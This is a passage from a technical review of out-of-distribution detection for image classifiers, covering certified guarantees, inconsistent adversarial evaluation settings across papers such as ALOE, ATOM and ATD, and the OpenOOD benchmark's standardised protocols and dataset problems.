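GOOD's guarantee comes with worse ordinary performance. In the table, GOOD100 is about five points less accurate than a normally trained classifier, and its AUROC without an attack is 20 points lower. ProoD avoids both losses, but its guarantee is weaker. Meinke and colleagues controlled the balance with a single parameter, a constant added to the discriminator's output that makes it more likely to classify an image as ID. Among the values that did at least as well as outlier exposure when there was no attack, they chose the one with the best guarantee.

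The size of the guarantee also varies with the task. On CIFAR-100, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was only 17% to 23% when the OOD data were real photographs. It was 57% to 67% on a version of ImageNet with larger pictures of nine kinds of animal, where the OOD data were pictures of flowers, aircraft and cars.

The guarantee almost vanishes at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues computed FPR95 with ID as the positive class. In one CIFAR-10 test with photographs of classrooms as OOD data, ProoD accepted none of the OOD images without an attack and 98.7% of them under attack, where the guaranteed limit was 100%. Its guaranteed AUROC on the same data was still 58%. Both results are possible because the FPR95 threshold depends only on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images. Nearly all attacked OOD images can score above that threshold even if the ID image scores higher in most pairs of ID and OOD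 images. Better proofs would not help here, because the attacks actually succeeded. Meinke and colleagues write that useful bounds on FPR95 under attack are beyond all current methods, including their own.

The guarantees of GOOD and ProoD also cover only changes to OOD images, up to a stated radius in the maximum norm. They do not prevent an attacker from getting an ID image rejected, and they do not cover joint attacks on ID images. Meinke and colleagues suggest combining ProoD with a classifier trained to resist perturbations. In their trial on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROC under attack was 75.6%, far higher than with the usual classifier, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 14.3%.

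Randomized smoothing, which offers a different kind of guarantee, averages the detector's output over many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added. A theorem then gives a radius within which the averaged decision cannot change. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) applies this to pictures of manufactured objects. Because the certified radius depends strongly on the threshold, the method computes certified true and false positive rates at every threshold and combines them into a certified AUROC. More noise would allow larger radii, but it can also hide the defects that the detector is supposed to find. For OOD detection, *TriScore* (2026) still cites ProoD as the example of certified work and makes only an empirical claim for its own detector.

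## How attack settings differ from paper to paper

Karunanayake and colleagues tabulate the attack and main result of 17 studies of robust OOD detection. Fourteen limit the perturbation by a norm, using five different limits: 0.001, 1/255, 0.01 and 8/255 in the maximum norm (ℓ∞), and 1.0 in the Euclidean norm (ℓ2). The largest maximum-norm limit is 31 times the smallest. The other three studies use common distortions such as blur, artificially generated images, or images with an adversarial patch. Most results are AUROC values, but some are attack success rates or detection rates. The table does not list whether the attacker perturbed in-distribution inputs, OOD inputs or both, how many steps the attack took, or which function it optimised, and each of these can change the result considerably.

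### The settings behind the published figures

Two of the defences, ATOM and ACET, apply adversarial training to outliers. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds an extra class for OOD images to the classifier and flags an image when that class has a high probability. Before each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, it uses the current network to rank 400,000 random outliers by how much they look like ID images. It skips the 50,000 that look most like ID images, since these may include real CIFAR objects, and trains on the next 100,000, half of them perturbed. ACET has no extra class and trains the classifier to have low confidence around outliers.

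RATIO, by Augustin, Meinke and Hein, has the same training objective as ALOE but uses ℓ2 perturbations. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues propose ATD in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022). ATD is a separate network that classifies whether an image's features look in-distribution.

All results in the following table are AUROC values under attack. For RATIO, GOOD and ProoD, the radius and the result come from the survey, and a dash marks a setting the survey does not list.

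| Method | Norm and radius | Steps | Function attacked | Side | ID data; OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE with ODIN | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 10 | Softmax output | ID and OOD | CIFAR-10; six photo datasets | 92.69% |
| ATOM | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40 | Probability of the OOD class | OOD | CIFAR-10; the same six | 88.94% |
| ACET, retrained for the ATOM paper | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40 | Softmax output | OOD | CIFAR-10; the same six | 78.05% |
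| ACET, original test | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 200 | Top class probability | OOD | CIFAR-10; noise | 99.9% |
| RATIO | ℓ2, 1.0 | – | – | – | CIFAR-10; SVHN, LSUN, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | 84.30% |
| GOOD | ℓ∞, 0.01 | – | Top class probability | OOD | CIFAR-10; three photo datasets and noise | 68.58% |
| ProoD | ℓ∞, 0.01 | – | Top class probability | OOD | CIFAR-10; three photo datasets and noise | 49.85% |
| Relative Mahalanobis (Fort) | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 30 | Detection score | OOD | CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | 71.84% |
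| ATD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 100 | Discriminator output | ID and OOD | CIFAR-10; eight datasets | 69.3% |

Some entries in the survey need correction or context. The 92.69% is for ALOE combined with ODIN, a detector that nudges each image towards higher confidence and then flattens the softmax probabilities. ALOE alone scored 91.26%. The survey credits Hein and colleagues with ACET's 78.05% at 8/255 on photographs, but that figure comes from the ATOM paper, which retrained ACET with photographs as outliers. Hein and colleagues attacked noise images at a radius of 0.3. The survey also lists Fort's attack as single-step, but he took 30 steps.

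ATD's entry of 69.3% is accurate but misleading next to ATOM's 88.94%, because ATD was attacked on both ID and OOD images, while ATOM was attacked only on OOD images. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked only OOD images, ATD scored 86.2%.

### What the radius and the norm change

In an appendix to the ALOE paper, Chen and colleagues repeat their CIFAR-10 test at larger perturbation radii. The attack still takes ten steps and perturbs both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

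| Detector | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 10.34% | 1.16% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Outlier exposure | 25.13% | 5.99% | 1.52% | 1.48% |
| Adversarial training with outlier exposure | 78.39% | 66.92% | 54.43% | 59.16% |
| ALOE | 91.26% | 83.26% | 73.46% | 75.52% |

At an attack radius of 1/255, outlier exposure is 15 points ahead of MSP. At 3/255 both are close to zero, so a test at a large radius cannot distinguish between weak detectors.

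Both adversarially trained networks score higher at 4/255 than at 3/255. A fixed network's worst-case score cannot rise with the radius, because every perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 4/255. Either the attack failed to find some images that fool the networks at 4/255, or the authors changed the training radius along with the test radius.

An ℓ2 radius has no exact equivalent in the maximum norm. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 can change all of them by

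$$\frac{1.0}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.018 \approx \frac{4.6}{255}$$

or can put the whole change into a few values. Conversely, a change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, which the ℓ2 limit forbids. Each attacker can therefore do things that the other cannot, and RATIO's 84.30% cannot be ranked against a result at 8/255.

A radius also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Many networks first subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tester applies the 8/255 limit after this division, the original pixel values can change by only 2/255, so the paper would report a radius four times as large as the one tested. Chen and colleagues and Azizmalayeri and colleagues both state that they scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, but a reader would have to check the code to see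 where each attack applies its limit.

### What the attack follows, and for how long

The strongest evidence on the choice of which function to attack concerns OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers and an image-reconstruction task to adversarial training. Its designers tested it only with attacks on the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to compare that attack with one on the detector.

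| Method | Attack on | Classification accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | classifier | 41.9% | 81.3% |
| OSAD | detector | 77.7% | 54.4% |
| ATD | classifier | 62.2% | 91.8% |
| ATD | detector | 84.7% | 83.7% |

OSAD's AUROC was 82.7% without an attack. The classifier attack barely changed it, while the detector attack lowered it by 28 points. Neither attack targeted both the classifier and the detector, so these figures do not measure what a joint attack could do.

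An attack aimed at the detector can still follow the wrong function. To raise the MSP of an OOD image, the attack in the ATOM paper maximises

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x+\delta)$$

This function is lowest when all classes are equally likely, so maximizing it pushes the output away from uniform. But very small probabilities raise it more than one large probability does. With ten classes, if two have about 50% each and the other eight have one in a million each, the function is 11.2 and MSP is about 50%. If one class has 99% and the other nine share the rest equally, MSP rises to 99% but the function is only 6.1.

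This may explain why MSP kept an attacked AUROC of 13.82% at 8/255 in the ATOM paper. Meinke and colleagues reduced an ordinary classifier to 0.6% at less than a third of that radius, though with different OOD images. The ALOE paper has a related problem with ODIN, because its attack targets the ordinary softmax output and ignores ODIN's flattening of the softmax and nudging of the input. Some of the 1.4 points that ODIN adds to ALOE may come from this mismatch.

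The number of steps matters less once the attack has stopped improving, but that point differs between networks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that 10 steps were enough for OSAD, while ATD needed 50. They also tied the step size to the radius and the number of steps $N$:

$$\alpha = \frac{2.5\,\varepsilon}{N}$$

The full path is then 2.5 times the radius, long enough to move a pixel value from one edge of its permitted range to the other. The ALOE and ATOM papers instead use a fixed step of 1/255. All three papers test each image from a single random starting point, so an unlucky start can cause the attack to miss a fooling image.

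### How the data and the scoring change the result

A larger radius does not always make a test harder. ACET's AUROC was 99.9% at a radius of 0.3 but 78.05% at 8/255, a radius almost ten times smaller. In the first test, the attacker had to make the network classify noise as in-distribution, while in the second the OOD images were already photographs.

Differences between ordinary OOD datasets also matter. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report separate results by dataset for a network with plain adversarial training. Without an attack, AUROC was 80.4% on handwritten digits and 75.1% on photographs of birds. An attack on the OOD images at 8/255 reduced it to 72.9% on the digits and 41.9% on the birds, widening the gap from 5 points to 31. Bird photographs are a hard case because bird is one of the CIFAR-10 classes. An average over several datasets therefore depends on how many such cases it includes.

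The choice of ID data has an effect of similar size. In the ALOE paper, MSP on an ordinary network had an AUROC of 73.27% under attack when the ID images were German traffic signs, but only 10.34% under the same attack when they came from CIFAR-10.

In the ATOM paper, the scoring alone makes one failed defence look much better than another. ROWL, by Sehwag and colleagues, gives each image a score of either 0 or 1. After the attack at 8/255, ROWL accepted 99.98% of OOD images and outlier exposure accepted 99.94%, but the reported AUROC was 49.49% for ROWL and 0.34% for outlier exposure. ROWL's AUROC was higher because nearly all of its ID and OOD images had the same score, and AUROC gives half credit for ties. Without that credit, it would be about 0.02%.

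The choice of metric can change which version of a method looks best. Chen and colleagues varied the share of ID-like outliers that ATOM skips. With 12.5%, their chosen value, AUROC under attack was 88.94% and the network accepted 20.55% of attacked OOD images at the FPR95 threshold. With 50%, AUROC rose to 95.16%, but the network accepted 22.39%. With no skipping, AUROC was only 73.11%. They ran each experiment once, so their results don't show how much these numbers vary between training runs.

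### Why ALOE's 92.69% does not beat ATOM's 88.94%

The tests of ALOE and ATOM both use CIFAR-10, the same six OOD datasets, the same type of network and outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. They differ mostly in the attack. ALOE's attack uses one eighth of the radius and a quarter of the steps of ATOM's, which makes the test easier, but it can perturb both ID and OOD images, which makes the test harder.

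No simple correction can put the two results on one scale. Both papers also tested several older detectors, but each paper used its own attack. Without an attack, the scores for each of the three detectors below differed by no more than two points between the papers, so the networks were similar.

| Detector | ALOE paper: 1/255, ID and OOD attacked | ATOM paper: 8/255, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|
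| MSP | 10.34% | 13.82% |
| Mahalanobis | 32.54% | 12.47% |
| Outlier exposure | 25.13% | 0.34% |

Moving from the first test to the second raises MSP by 3 points, from last place to first, and lowers outlier exposure by 25. If changing the test can reverse the order of these detectors, a four-point gap between ALOE and ATOM doesn't show which is more robust.

The appendix to the ALOE paper reports results at a radius closer to ATOM's, but they still don't show which method is more robust. At 4/255, ALOE with ODIN scored 78.83%, ten points below ATOM's score at 8/255. However, ALOE had to withstand attacks on both ID and OOD images, and ATOM's training includes no perturbed ID images. A fair comparison would run the same attack on both networks, first on ID and OOD images separately and then on both together.

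### One attack for the earlier defences

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested a larger group of methods. They argued that earlier tests had used very small perturbation radii, left in-distribution (ID) images unperturbed, or attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Their own end-to-end attack used PGD to follow the gradient of the detection score through the whole system, at radii of 4/255 and 8/255.

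The ID data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the eight OOD datasets included handwritten digits, scenes, birds, flowers and household objects. The group tested standard detectors built on vision transformers and on OpenGAN, which trains a discriminator with artificial OOD examples. They also tested ordinary adversarial training, OSAD, ALOE, the variant of ALOE that leaves the outliers unperturbed, and helper-based adversarial training (HAT). HAT is a classifier defence that aims to lose less accuracy on clean images, and nobody had used it for OOD detection before.

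"Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!" trained all the defences at a radius of 8/255. It combined each classifier with four scores: MSP, the Mahalanobis score, the relative Mahalanobis score and OpenMax, which recalibrates the logits using distributions fitted to each class. Two forms of OpenGAN brought the number of earlier detectors to 26. The paper attacked these detectors with 10 steps and its own method, ATD, with 100.

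The following table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 for some of the methods. ATOM was tested in a separate experiment with 100 steps, which covered only the larger radius.

| Detector | No attack | ID attacked, 8/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 | Both attacked, 8/255 | Both attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 47.3% | 42.5% | 26.6% | 31.8% |
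| Adversarial training, OpenMax | 80.5% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 20.8% | 48.9% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% | 53.5% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% | 37.3% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% | 63.3% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% | – |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% | 88.3% |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that almost all earlier defences do worse than random detection (50%). This is true when the attacker perturbs both sides at 8/255, where the best earlier detector, HAT with OpenMax, reached 41.5%, but not in every setting they tested. With only one side attacked, HAT stayed above 50% with all four scores, and so did ALOE with MSP. With both sides attacked at 4/255, seven of the 26 earlier detectors were above 50%.

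According to the group's appendix, the harshest setting, which attacks both ID and OOD images, shows how the score distributions move, but attacking only one of the two is more reasonable in practice. Most earlier detectors lose much of their performance in either case. The vision transformer, the best detector without an attack, fell from 99.5% to 13.6% when the attacker perturbed only ID images.

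ALOE's result also depends on more than the attack. At 4/255, with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images attacked, Chen and colleagues had reported 75.52%, while the retest gave 37.3%. Both attacks took ten steps of 1/255 from a random start at this radius, so the 38-point gap must come mainly from the function the attack optimized, the training or the test images. The training did differ, because the retest used food photographs as outliers instead of the much broader Tiny Images. Even without an attack, the retested network scored 84.3%, compared with 98.34% in the ALOE paper. The retest shows that ALOE does not work well with every set of outliers, but it does not refute the original figure.

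The retest of ATOM probably used too weak an attack. It attacked only OOD images, at a radius of 8/255, and measured an AUROC of 44.7% on CIFAR-10 and 72.8% on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues had obtained 8.6% and 0.2% at a radius of 0.01, with SVHN as OOD data. The OOD datasets differ, but such low scores at a much smaller radius suggest that the retest's end-to-end PGD attack failed to find many images that would have fooled the detector. A shared attack makes results easier to compare, but it can still rank networks in the wrong order if it fails more often on some than on others.

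### How ATD works and how well it did

ATD starts from a HAT classifier, removes the last layer and keeps the features $h(x)$. A discriminator $D$ then learns to give high values to ID features and low values to OOD features. It sees perturbed ID images, perturbed outliers and artificial features from a generator $G$, which learns to produce features that the discriminator mistakes for ID. With $w$ for the weight of the real outliers, set to 0.5, the objective is

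$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Big[\log \min_{\delta} D(h(x+\delta))\Big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\delta} D(h(x+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the random noise fed to the generator. The first term trains the discriminator to accept ID images under the most damaging permitted perturbation, and the second trains it to reject outliers under the most damaging perturbation permitted for them. ATD does not perturb the generated features, because they are already meant to fool the discriminator and attacking them as well brought no improvement.

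Much of ATD's robustness comes from HAT. Under attack on both sides at 8/255, ATD's AUROC was 2.9% with features from an ordinary classifier, 51.1% with HAT features but a discriminator trained without perturbed images, and 69.3% with the full method. In the same test on CIFAR-100, ATD scored 55.3% and the best earlier detector scored 36.3%. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, their scores at 4/255 were 63.5% and 30.9%.

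The people who designed this test also designed ATD, the method that scored best on it. Some of their choices worked against ATD. They attacked it with ten times as many steps as they used on the earlier detectors, and a weak attack would have made those detectors look better. They also ran AutoAttack on ATD, which lowered its AUROC under attack on both sides only from 69.3% to 68.8%. Perturbations prepared on seven other detectors did much less damage to ATD than the direct attack, as one would expect if its gradients are informative.

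Other choices may have favoured ATD. Its training matches the harshest setting of the test, with perturbed ID images, perturbed outliers and a radius of 8/255. The study retrained the earlier methods with that radius and a narrow set of outliers, whatever their designers had intended. The 69.3% is also only an upper bound on worst-case performance. ATD's lead over the retrained detectors is large, but an outside group would have to repeat the comparison, with each method trained as its designers recommend, to show that the lead holds more generally.

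### Whether practice has converged

The ATOM paper already offered a common evaluation framework in 2020, with public code and four kinds of OOD input: clean images, PGD-attacked images, images with common corruptions, and corrupted images with a PGD perturbation added. To corrupt an OOD image, the tester makes 75 versions with different types and degrees of noise, blur, weather or digital distortion, and keeps the one that looks most like ID data. Adding a PGD perturbation to that version can do far more damage than PGD alone. With SVHN as ID data, it lowered ATOM's AUROC from 98.00% to 49.52%. In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used other OOD datasets and a different step size, attacked both ID and OOD images, and left out the corruptions.

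The closest thing to a shared setting is a radius of 8/255, which Azizmalayeri and colleagues call the commonly used value for CIFAR-10. The survey lists this radius for five of its 17 studies. Even among these five, ATOM's figure is for attacks on OOD images only, while ATD's is for attacks on both in-distribution and OOD images. ROWL's figure is an attack success rate of 7.40%, which cannot be compared directly with either. A fourth study, by Megyeri and colleagues, reports an AUROC of 86.00% with SVHN as its only OOD dataset.

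Karunanayake and colleagues also question whether attacks on OOD images need a radius at all. An attacker who perturbs a stop sign has to keep it recognisable, but one who wants to pass off an unfamiliar object as ID may be free to choose any picture of it, or to change the picture visibly. In one example from the survey, testers searched transformed and artificially generated OOD images for those a detector would most readily accept, and ATOM's AUROC was 69.35%. This test measures something different from robustness within 8/255, so the two kinds of result are not interchangeable.

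More recent work has not settled on one protocol. *HALO* (2025) adapts TRADES, an adversarial training method for classifiers that balances performance on clean and perturbed images. It reports the best results to date on several datasets and under several attack settings, as well as resistance to attacks transferred from other networks. Because it covers several settings, later authors are more likely to find one that matches their own. But *HALO*'s performance also depends on its hyperparameters, so anyone comparing against it has to state which version they used and how they chose it.

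*TriScore* (2026) and the ALOE paper also still disagree about perturbed ID images. Agreeing on the radius and number of steps would not resolve this, and a detector that improved on one paper's test could get worse on the other's.

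## What OpenOOD standardises for unattacked images

Research on unattacked images once had the same problem with incompatible tests. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) complained in *OpenOOD* that some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well. Other tests had become so easy that scores exceeded 99%, and papers that used the same datasets prepared the images differently. The team therefore built a library that ran 35 methods under common settings.

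Zhang and colleagues released OpenOOD version 1.5 in June 2023. They had compared the test settings of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD datasets. Some authors had also tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they later used for testing, which makes the reported scores too high.

### One detector's path through the CIFAR-10 test

KNN, short for k-nearest neighbours, is a post-hoc detector that stores the classifier's features for the training images. Its score for a new image is the negative distance from the image's features to the $k$-th closest stored ones, so an image that resembles nothing in the training set scores low. In OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test, it goes through four steps:

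1. **Training.** The classifier is a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Zhang and colleagues train it three times from different random starts. OpenOOD offers the resulting networks for download, so that every post-hoc detector can use the same ones.
2. **Tuning.** The library tries several values of $k$ and keeps the one with the best AUROC on a validation set. This set has 1,000 images held out from the CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 OOD images from 20 classes that do not occur in the OOD test data.
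3. **Testing.** KNN scores the other 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the images of six OOD datasets.
4. **Averaging.** The library computes AUROC for each OOD dataset and averages it within two groups, near-OOD and far-OOD. The published figure is the mean over the three networks, with its standard deviation.

KNN's AUROC is 90.64% (±0.20) on near-OOD data and 92.96% (±0.14) on far-OOD data. MSP's is 88.03% (±0.25) and 90.73% (±0.43) on the same networks. KNN's lead of more than two points is much larger than the variation between training runs, which a single run could not have shown.

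The library also reports FPR95 and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. The 2022 OpenOOD paper treats ID as the positive class, while the 2023 paper treats OOD as positive, so their FPR95 values are not directly comparable.

OpenOOD also standardises the outlier training set for methods that need one, such as outlier exposure. For CIFAR-10, this set consists of images from 597 ImageNet classes that overlap with neither the CIFAR classes nor the OOD test classes.

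### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Near-OOD images resemble the ID data, so they are harder to detect than far-OOD images. OpenOOD uses the following test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

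For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD groups datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD by the content of their images. A CIFAR-100 picture of a bottle is near-OOD because it shows a single object, as CIFAR-10 pictures do, and both datasets come from the same larger collection. A detector therefore has to identify the object as unfamiliar and cannot rely on differences in image quality or style. Handwritten digits, surface patterns and landscapes are far-OOD because they differ from CIFAR-10 in appearance as well as meaning. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because the images showed CIFAR-10 classes.

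The 1,000 ImageNet classes are so varied that distance in meaning is hard to define. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the OOD datasets by how hard they are for detectors. The harder, near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 classes from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The far-OOD datasets cover plants (iNaturalist), patterns and miscellaneous photographs.

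The ImageNet-1K test is less strict than the CIFAR-10 test in two respects. It uses one publicly available classifier, usually a ResNet-50, instead of classifiers from three training runs. Its OOD validation images come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets, so tuning on them is not fully independent of the test.

### The full-spectrum setting

In the standard setting, all ID test images come from the same source as the training data. The full-spectrum setting adds images of the ID classes under changed conditions. ImageNet-C has blur, noise and other corruptions, ImageNet-R has drawings and other styles, and ImageNet-V2 has newly collected photographs. The detector should accept all of these as ID. The OOD images stay the same, so any drop in AUROC comes from the added ID images.

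For most detectors on ImageNet-1K, near-OOD AUROC drops by more than ten points. MSP falls from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, falls the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Detectors evidently flag changes in style or image quality as unfamiliar content.

Zhang and colleagues consider this a failure, because a person would still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Chen and colleagues take the same view of perturbed ID images. But adding the shifted images lowers the classifier's accuracy from 76% to 54%, so a detector meant to warn of errors would correctly flag many of them.

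### What common testing revealed

The following AUROC values from Zhang and colleagues are for the standard setting. ASH sets most of the activations in a late layer of the network to zero and simplifies the rest. The relative Mahalanobis score is the variant that Fort attacked.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
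| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| ODIN | 82.87% | 87.96% | 74.75% | 89.47% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20% | 89.72% | 55.44% | 74.25% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% | 92.20% | 76.99% | 86.38% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82% | 96.00% | – | – |

No method is best on every dataset. ASH is the best of these detectors on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10, where it scores 13 points below MSP on near-OOD data. KNN beats MSP on CIFAR-10 but falls behind it on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD data. A paper that tested only one of these ID datasets could have presented ASH or KNN as a clear improvement.

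Some earlier gains shrink or disappear in OpenOOD. Liu and colleagues had reported that the energy score beat MSP by one AUROC point on CIFAR-10. In OpenOOD, energy is half a point worse than MSP on near-OOD data and half a point better on far-OOD data, and both differences are within the variation between runs. The original papers on ODIN and the Mahalanobis score had tuned their settings on test data. When tuned on separate validation data, both methods do worse on CIFAR-10 than MSP, which has nothing to tune. Other settings changed too, so tuning may not fully explain this.

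Repeated runs also showed that some methods were unstable. On CIFAR-10's far-OOD data, OpenGAN averaged 54.61% with a standard deviation of 15.51 points. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had measured 97.1% without an attack for a version of OpenGAN that works on features, though with a different set-up.

OOD detection has improved faster on easy data than on hard data. On ImageNet-1K, ASH improves on MSP by 10.5 points for far-OOD images but by only 2.2 points for near-OOD images. The best near-OOD result, 82.16%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of distorted copies of each image. AugMix was designed to improve classification under changed conditions, not to detect OOD images.

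### How the protocol itself changed the results

Some methods rank differently in the two versions of OpenOOD. In the 2022 version, KNN had a near-OOD AUROC of 80.8% on ImageNet and MSP had 69.3%. In the 2023 version, KNN had 71.1% and MSP had 76.0%. Both versions used a ResNet-50 but shared no near-OOD datasets. One of the dropped datasets was ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. This selection puts MSP on a ResNet-50 at a particular disadvantage.

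Outlier exposure changed even more. Its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.4% in 2022 to 94.8% in 2023 on the same two near-OOD datasets. The first version used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, and Yang and colleagues note that this set contains images that are not OOD. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about pictures of CIFAR-10 classes may explain the low score. The set also shares classes with the OOD test data, which should have made the test too easy. Zhang and colleagues replaced the outliers to remove this overlap.

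### The library and leaderboard in 2026

GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the official repository page from 14 June 2026, still lists version 1.5 as the latest release, though contributors have kept adding to it. The page lists more than 60 methods and ImageNet-ES, another set of shifted ID images for the full-spectrum test. Researchers submit leaderboard results by opening an issue on GitHub. The automatic search for detector settings is off by default, so anyone comparing two results has to check whether both used it.

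OpenOOD's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six rankings, none of which covers attacked images. Four are for the standard setting, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The other two are for the full-spectrum setting, on the ImageNet tests.

### ID objects in the OOD test sets

An OOD test image should contain no object from an ID class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked this for ImageNet-1K by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets, and found two kinds of error. Sometimes an entire OOD class belongs to an ID class, as with "hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay". In other cases an ID object also appears in the image, such as a plate in a picture of a table knife.

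| OOD dataset | Images showing an ID class | Used in OpenOOD v1.5 for ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | no |
| Species | 57.0% | no |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | yes, near-OOD |
| Textures | 25.6% | yes, far-OOD |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | no |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | yes, far-OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | yes, far-OOD |

OOD test images that contain ID objects penalise good detectors. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised oranges in the background with enough confidence to accept the image, which counted as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as a correct detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with ID objects from their Species sample, the false positive rate fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis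 score, so those images had hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

They also limit the scores that a detector can reach. Suppose a perfect detector scores every true OOD image below every ID image, and gives the mislabelled images in SSB-hard the same range of scores as other ID images. It wins all comparisons with true OOD images and half of those with mislabelled ones, so its AUROC is

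$$0.584 \times 1 + 0.416 \times 0.5 \approx 0.79$$

At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it would also accept about 40% of SSB-hard images. A detector that scored well above 79% on this dataset would have to reject images it should accept.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") dataset to avoid these errors. They inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five guesses as a reminder of the 1,000 ID classes, and left out any image they were unsure about. Many newer detectors had difficulty improving consistently on MSP on this cleaner data.

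OpenOOD includes NINCO, but averages it with SSB-hard in the near-OOD score. SSB-hard could be replaced. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another manually checked dataset, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

### Rankings that depend on the classifier's training

A shared classifier makes results comparable, but the detectors' ranking may not hold for other classifiers. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used OpenOOD to run 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. They tested on eight OOD datasets, including OpenOOD's five for ImageNet-1K.

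Krumpl and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%. The particular combination of network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. Several detectors, including ASH, did best or nearly best on the ordinary ResNet-50 on which researchers usually develop and test them. They conclude that a benchmark should use many differently trained networks.

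Higher classification accuracy does not guarantee better detection either. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the ordinary network's accuracy, and then declined slightly. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) found that newer versions of the trained networks in torchvision, a widely used library, are more accurate but considerably worse at OOD detection. A test protocol therefore has to specify the exact version of the network, since "ResNet-50" alone is ambiguous.

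### Leakage in near-OOD tests

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigated a near-OOD test in which a detector had an AUROC of only 32.6%. The ID data were scanned documents, and the test treated memos as OOD even though the data used to train the classifier and fit the detector included memos, so the detector's scores correctly marked them as familiar. Removing memos from the training data raised AUROC to 91.1%.

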